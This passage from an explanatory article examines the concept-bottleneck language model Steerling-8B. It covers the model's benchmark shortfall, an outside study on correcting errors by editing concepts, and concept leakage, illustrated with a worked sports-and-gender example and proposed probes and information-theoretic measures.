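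Steerling-8B trails its peers by more in some comparisons than it does on average. On MMLU, it scores 46.4%, while the four strongest peers score between 64 and 66%. After instruction tuning, it averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% average for five comparable models. LLaDA 8B, the only other diffusion model in the comparison, scores 54.7%.

Factors other than the concept module explain some of this. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, and its pretraining text contained little mathematics and code. The researchers also masked too many tokens late in pretraining, after which the MMLU score dropped by about a quarter. Mid-training reversed much of that drop. Because of these other factors, the benchmarks also can't show that the module does little harm to performance.

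All these results come from the developer. *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), a separate study, used Steerling-8B's own controls to replace predicted concept strengths with chosen values, and also experimented on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. According to its full title, mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". This counts against the hope that people could repair wrong answers by editing the concepts behind them, but it doesn't contradict the agreement condition, which concerns only whether a logit changes by the predicted amount.

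The study wrongly describes all 33,732 concepts in the model's library as medical, when only 8% are. If the library has no concept for a fact that the model got wrong, editing named concepts cannot supply that fact. The study also appeared some months before Guide Labs' paper, so it may have tested an earlier version of Steerling-8B.

### Concept leakage

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a concept can carry information its label leaves out. Mahinpei and others described this problem, known as concept leakage, in 2021. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. The explanation is still causally faithful, because removing the variable changes the logits exactly as predicted, but it fails the interpretation condition because the label is incomplete.

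Leakage is possible because concept strengths are graded. Suppose a model has two sports concepts, "team games" and "tournaments". At full strength, each adds 10 to the logit for "match", but "team games" also adds 4 to the logit for "her". In texts about women's sport the strengths are 0.9 and 0.6, and in texts about men's sport they are 0.6 and 0.9. Both kinds of text add 15 to the logit for "match", but texts about women's sport add 3.6 to the logit for "her" and texts about men's sport add 2.4. That difference makes "her" 3.3 times as likely in texts about women's sport, relative to a word whose logit stays the same. A user would see two correctly detected sports concepts and no mention of gender.

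The concept loss allows such patterns because it applies to whole chunks. If a concept has a strength of 0.5 at each of three masked tokens, its probability for the chunk is $1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$. A strength of 0.875 at one token and zero at the other two gives the same probability and therefore the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine where in a chunk a concept is active, and that position can carry other information.

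Independent training prevents this because $f$ is trained only on the true labels, but in joint training the loss on the final answer can adjust the concept strengths in whatever way improves the answer. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) questioned joint training for a related reason. They traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

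Madsen and colleagues compromise between the two. During training they replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, a technique called teacher forcing. They do this every time at first, then gradually less often. They compared two one-billion-parameter models, one that continued to receive the labelled concepts half the time and one that ended up with only its own predictions. Both performed equally well on language, but alignment reached about 3.7 in the model that still received labels and stalled near 2.6 in the other.

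This is indirect evidence on leakage, because alignment measures a concept's direction, not the information carried by its strength. But it does show that concepts can stop matching their names without affecting benchmark performance.

Steerling-8B received the labelled concepts half the time in pretraining and stopped receiving them during mid-training, because labels are not available when the model is in use. Alignment did not fall afterwards, which suggests the directions keep their meanings once formed. But the model then relied entirely on concept strengths it computed itself, and the paper does not measure how much extra information these came to carry.

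The independence loss doesn't solve this either. It penalizes the unknown part for repeating information in the known part, so it doesn't penalize gender information that is only in the sports concepts.

Researchers have proposed measuring leakage with information theory. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites one such proposal, by Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues. In the sports example, if half the sports texts concern women, the label "sports" provides no information about gender among those texts, but the pair of strengths provides one bit, which such a measure could capture.

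*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) draws on a method for limiting the information that concepts can carry. In its general form, an information bottleneck minimises

$$I(\hat{\mathbf{c}};\mathbf{x}) - \beta\, I(\hat{\mathbf{c}};y) ,$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one variable provides about another and $\beta$ sets the balance. This removes details of the input that don't help with the answer. It is less suited to removing leaks that do help, such as gender when the next word is "her" or "his", because the formula has no term for what the labels mean.

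A more direct test of Steerling-8B would be to train a probe to predict gender from the strengths of the sports concepts, using only texts labeled with those concepts. If the probe succeeded, that would be evidence that the strengths leak information about gender. The researchers could then replace the graded strengths with zeros and ones from the Atlas labels and measure the rise in loss. The loss would probably rise even without a leak, because the labels don't specify which tokens a concept applies to. Comparing this loss with the loss from token-level labels, which the group already produced for the steering phases, would help separate that effect from leakage.
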